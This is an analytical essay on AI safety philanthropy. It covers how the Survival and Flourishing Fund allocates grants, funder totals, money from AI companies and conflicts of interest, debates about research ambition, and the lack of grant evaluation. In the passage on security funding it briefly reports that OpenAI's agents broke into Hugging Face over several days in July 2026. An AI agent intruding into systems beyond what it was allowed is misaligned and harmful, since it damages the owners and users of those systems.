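Recommenders cannot study every application carefully, and the fund requires them only to skim each one that has won a speculation grant. This division of labour is sensible because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get an application funded. However, all of them may only skim an unfamiliar applicant's proposal, while several will already have an opinion of a well-known applicant. Recommenders with little time are likely to rely on reputation, which is a poor way to find what other funders have overlooked.

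A recommender from the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender called the decisions "moderately good", guessing that they achieved over half the value that a better system could have with the same budget. Ashkie replied that the company already sets aside time in meetings for technical complaints, and that it planned to interview recommenders as the round ended and then make the most useful improvements.

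### Nobody follows the grants

No one has published a comparison of past rounds with what the grantees later achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in general it "does not track grantee activity after a grant", and it leaves any reporting requirements to the organisations that pay the grants. It gives feedback only to successful applicants.

The fund describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, so a low success rate would be weak evidence against it. But this approach gives a donor even more reason to find out which grants succeeded and who spotted them. The S-process depends on Tallinn's judgement of each recommender. Without records of results, he has to base that judgement mostly on their reasoning and reputation, and he may see a recommender who champions a string of failures as simply bold.

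Such a check would be difficult, since it could take decades to learn whether a project reduced the risk of human extinction. Still, an evaluator could ask within a few years whether a team finished its work, whether anyone used it and whether another donor would have paid for it. The 2025 announcement would be a good starting point, because it separates money allocated by the average of all recommenders from money allocated through particular tracks. If the projects with a few strong supporters produced more of the big successes, that would be the first direct evidence that the method finds good work an ordinary panel would miss.

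## How these grants fit into AI safety funding

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety grants. The fullest public estimate, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), lists what each large funder gave in 2025 and what it expects to give in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses based on public statements, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder (million dollars) | 2025 | 2026, expected |
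|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Longview advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, paid to start the Cooperative AI Foundation. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their staff. The table covers grants rather than the whole field, so it leaves out government programmes and the safety research that AI companies do themselves.

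Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a slightly narrower definition and reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026.

Most of this money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna said that other donors provided over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025, which is about a fifth of its giving to all causes. Moskovitz also funds the field through Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the latter's main 2026 round and is paying $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended.

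### Money from AI companies and their staff

AI companies have given little to outside safety researchers through joint funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several charitable partners in late 2023. It started with just over $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. The fund now appears to be winding down.

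The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become much larger. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that it holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. But Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is based on little evidence. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants.

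Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that the amount depends on the share price. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

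The company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. It says that much of its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, so outside safety researchers may receive little of the money.

In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if donors spent 10% of their assets annually. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than every funder in the table expects to give in 2026.

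### The foresight organisations' share

The Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute are not in the table, and neither publishes a full total for its AI safety grants in 2025. A low and a high count give a rough range:

| 2025, million dollars | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1.5 (its AI safety spending in 2024) | 5.5 (top of its announced budget) |
| Future of Life Institute | 7.1 (eight published awards) | 26.7 (all its grants to charities) |
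| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 (AI only) | 35 (everything) |
| Total | 37.6 | 67.2 |
| Share of AI safety grants | 7% | 11% |

The shares cover these three organisations and the other funders on Manifund's list. The high count is an overestimate because it includes campaigning and some work unrelated to AI. In both counts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund provides at least half the money, and the Foresight Institute's share is below 1%. In 2026, the institute's budget of about $3 million would be less than 0.2% of the field's funding.

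The Foresight Institute can still matter if it funds work that larger funders miss. Coefficient's 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the institute's usual grant is $30,000 to $100,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a platform for small AI safety projects, argues that many independent researchers and early projects fall below the large funders' threshold.

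Other funders are now filling that gap too. The new platform's first round gave $1 million to 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. By 1 November, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, had made 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide, compared with about three months at the Foresight Institute.

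### Did the early grants bring in larger funders?

A small grant can have a large effect if it persuades a richer funder to enter the field. In computer security, the timing is at least consistent with this. The Foresight Institute gave security more attention in its workshops from 2020 and began making AI grants in August 2023. The AI Safety Fund asked for cybersecurity proposals in late 2024. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

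A simpler explanation is that AI became good at hacking. Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Coefficient attributes the urgency of its AI work to faster technical progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and its staff's use of AI. It does not mention any smaller funder's example. Before the institute's programme began, governments were also paying for some of this work, including Gernot Heiser's operating system, seL4.

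The case is weaker for multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation entered the field two years before the Foresight Institute made its first AI grants, and it helped inspire the $10 million joint fund of 2026. The AI Safety Fund separately supported two multi-agent projects, including a University of Toronto study of how AI agents punish one another. The institute's most likely contribution was supporting people such as Christian Schroeder de Witt, but he also had other funders.

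An early grant has some value even if a larger funder would have come along anyway. Coefficient argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. On that reasoning, a security grant in 2023 may have given a team up to three years' head start, but it did not create the field.

A funder can more credibly claim to have caused a project if its staff wrote the plan and looked for founders. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes this as active grantmaking. The Foresight Institute does part of this through its calls for proposals, which suggest projects but leave applicants to form the teams.

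### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The security projects the Foresight Institute requested in 2025 included mathematical proofs that systems behave as designed. The company Anthropic later did this kind of work on a much larger scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 22 October that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first.

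People needed 20 person-years to verify seL4. The new proofs often establish something narrower. One set, for example, shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, proofs of this kind now take far less labour, and most programmers had considered the method too expensive to use.

The institute was right about the subject, but its money could hardly have produced this result. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, its first-year AI budget would have paid for about a quarter of a project like seL4. Verification became cheap because AI companies built better models for commercial reasons, and those companies also want secure software.

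Brain emulation, by contrast, has stayed a small field. Few companies expect to profit soon from a map of a mouse brain, so a grant there is much more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. But that work is also much less likely to make AI safer in time. High additionality justifies a grant only if the project would be useful, and usefulness is hardest to show for the institute's most neglected subjects.

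### Are AI safety funders averse to ambition?

In 2026 AI safety researchers argued over whether their funders discouraged ambitious research, a fault that foresight organisations see in public agencies. Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote that he wished the typical safety researcher would tackle much more ambitious problems. He thought "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and praised people who had taken risks on ideas that failed.

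Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research group Redwood Research, agreed with Braun about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards current problems. He disagreed about funding, and thought readers of the forum where they were writing were too credulous about novel, ambitious ideas. His main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. He thought it had probably been bad for the AI safety field because its researchers could have done something better. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He did not want to encourage more people to work on deep learning theory or on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

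Braun named both of those subjects, along with Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI, as ambitious work worth trying. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes has funding. Braun accepted this, but said Byrnes could probably earn ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company. He also said he had not meant that grantmakers could easily solve the problem. In any field, it is hard to fund projects that have no short-term milestones, especially when the researchers lack the usual credentials.

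By the end, the two men disagreed mainly about how much more valuable ambitious research is than incremental research, and neither offered a way to measure the difference. Both have a stake in the answer, since Braun works on interpretability and Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Some recent decisions by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, look fairly bold. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so an enthusiast does not have to persuade a sceptical panel. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start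 "ambitious AI safety initiatives".

However, when Coefficient writes about ambition, it often means bigger budgets and faster hiring, whereas Braun means problems that researchers may fail to solve. A very large grant to a proven team can be a cautious choice. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) includes "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", but most of the other topics, of which there are about twenty, concern testing or inspecting current kinds of models.

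Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had earlier given two other reasons for its limited technical funding. It had too few grantmakers and had found surprisingly few "excellent, shovel-ready" projects. Long-horizon research is seldom shovel-ready, so a search for such projects could miss the work Braun wants. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes the opposite approach, which is to look for technical work that might still apply to strongly superintelligent systems. The Foresight Institute's preference for milestones within one to three years puts it closer to Favaloro's position than to Braun's.

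### Fortunes tied to AI companies

Redwood, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face attack, depends heavily on Coefficient's money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The people who check on AI companies may lose their funding if share prices fall, and they benefit if prices rise, even though they are supposed to criticise those companies.

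Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, their spokesperson said they moved the stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid personally profiting from it. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient says that it and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, will normally donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

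Tallinn, who also invested early in Anthropic, has defended himself differently, arguing that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

These answers address personal profit better than dependence on share prices. A charity that holds Anthropic shares still has less to give if the price falls. Tallinn sees this as an advantage, because AI would presumably be less urgent in a world where AI companies were worth little. But one company's shares can also fall because a rival has overtaken it, and the charity would then have less money to address the same danger.

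A large donor's politics can also limit policy research. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. He said critics had greatly exaggerated the restriction and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. These recommendations help applicants only if the other donors are big enough, and in 2025 all of them together gave much less than Coefficient.

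### Shared beliefs

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more basic objection in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They argue that a group of related ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics drives the pursuit of AGI. The group includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now). They would prefer developers to build AI systems that have narrow purposes and can be tested. The Foresight Institute fits their description better than most funders because it has promoted nanotechnology, life extension, brain emulation and AI.

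In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects to donors who think they know better than everyone else where money should go. He also points to personal ties, such as the marriage of Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, from which Coefficient grew.

Berger conceded to Smith that effective altruism has "a lot of baggage" and that Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure. But he said that many of his staff come from outside it, and that no community has a monopoly on doing good well. He also thinks philanthropy should support causes that have strong ethical arguments behind them but that neither voters nor markets will back. This is a reasonable defence of funding unusual causes, as AI safety was in 2015, but it is less convincing as a defence of a few donors' power over a subject that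 now affects everyone.

An idea's history does not determine whether it is true, and many people who reject longtermism also worry about dangerous AI. Shared beliefs can still distort funding if they determine, before anyone reads the proposals, which dangers applicants have to take seriously.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It concludes that these activities reinforce one another and sustain a community with common moral convictions. For example, Coefficient sends newcomers to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient is its primary funder. Funders also share evaluators, so a researcher turned down by one may be assessed by the same person at another. Lowe Lundin runs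 the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, as do Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that every grantmaker has a limited view, and that giving small budgets to many people finds projects a central staff would miss. But it also says that many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, so regranting may add more judges without adding many new points of view. Berger has also said there is "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches".

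### How funders have evaluated past grants

Few of these funders have checked what their grants achieved. Open Philanthropy's review of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition is unusually frank, but it relied on staff impressions after about a year and a half. The Long-Term Future Fund published no narrative report on grants it made after March 2024. Coefficient's Berger said Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", but Coefficient funded Redwood and so was judging its own grantee.

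Manifund's *Trace* (2026) is a database of AI safety grants that draws on records from the Foresight Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. By November it covered more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. It records who paid whom, but not what the recipients accomplished. AI assigns most of the subject labels, and some of the totals are guesses.

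Manifund has also reviewed its own grants. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that received its first funding, $143,000, from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then won the $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund treated the early grant like a share in a start-up and calculated that its value had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost.

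This method measures whether a later funder agreed with an earlier one. An investor profits from a higher valuation, but for a charity the $160 million is a cost, and Resolution has not yet shown what the money will achieve. Manifund also chose its successes in hindsight, partly by asking Claude to rank its grants. It defends this by saying that giving is hits-based, meaning that a few large successes can justify many failures. That is fair if the successes are real, but later fundraising can't show that they are, especially when the funders share the same assumptions.

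A much smaller grant is a better example. In October 2023 Manifund paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Robert Long, the philosopher who had spoken at the Foresight Institute's brain emulation workshop. He would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first officially commissioned welfare tests of leading AI models. This account comes from the people who gave and received the money, but it at least describes what would probably have happened without it.

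A fairer test would also follow the applicants who were not funded. In grantmaking.ai's first round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the round had money for only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. A follow-up in two years could check how many of those teams had found other funding, changed their plans or given up. The comparison would be imperfect, because the funded projects may have been better from the start. If the organisers held a lottery among the endorsed projects next time, they could measure what a $30,000 grant changes.
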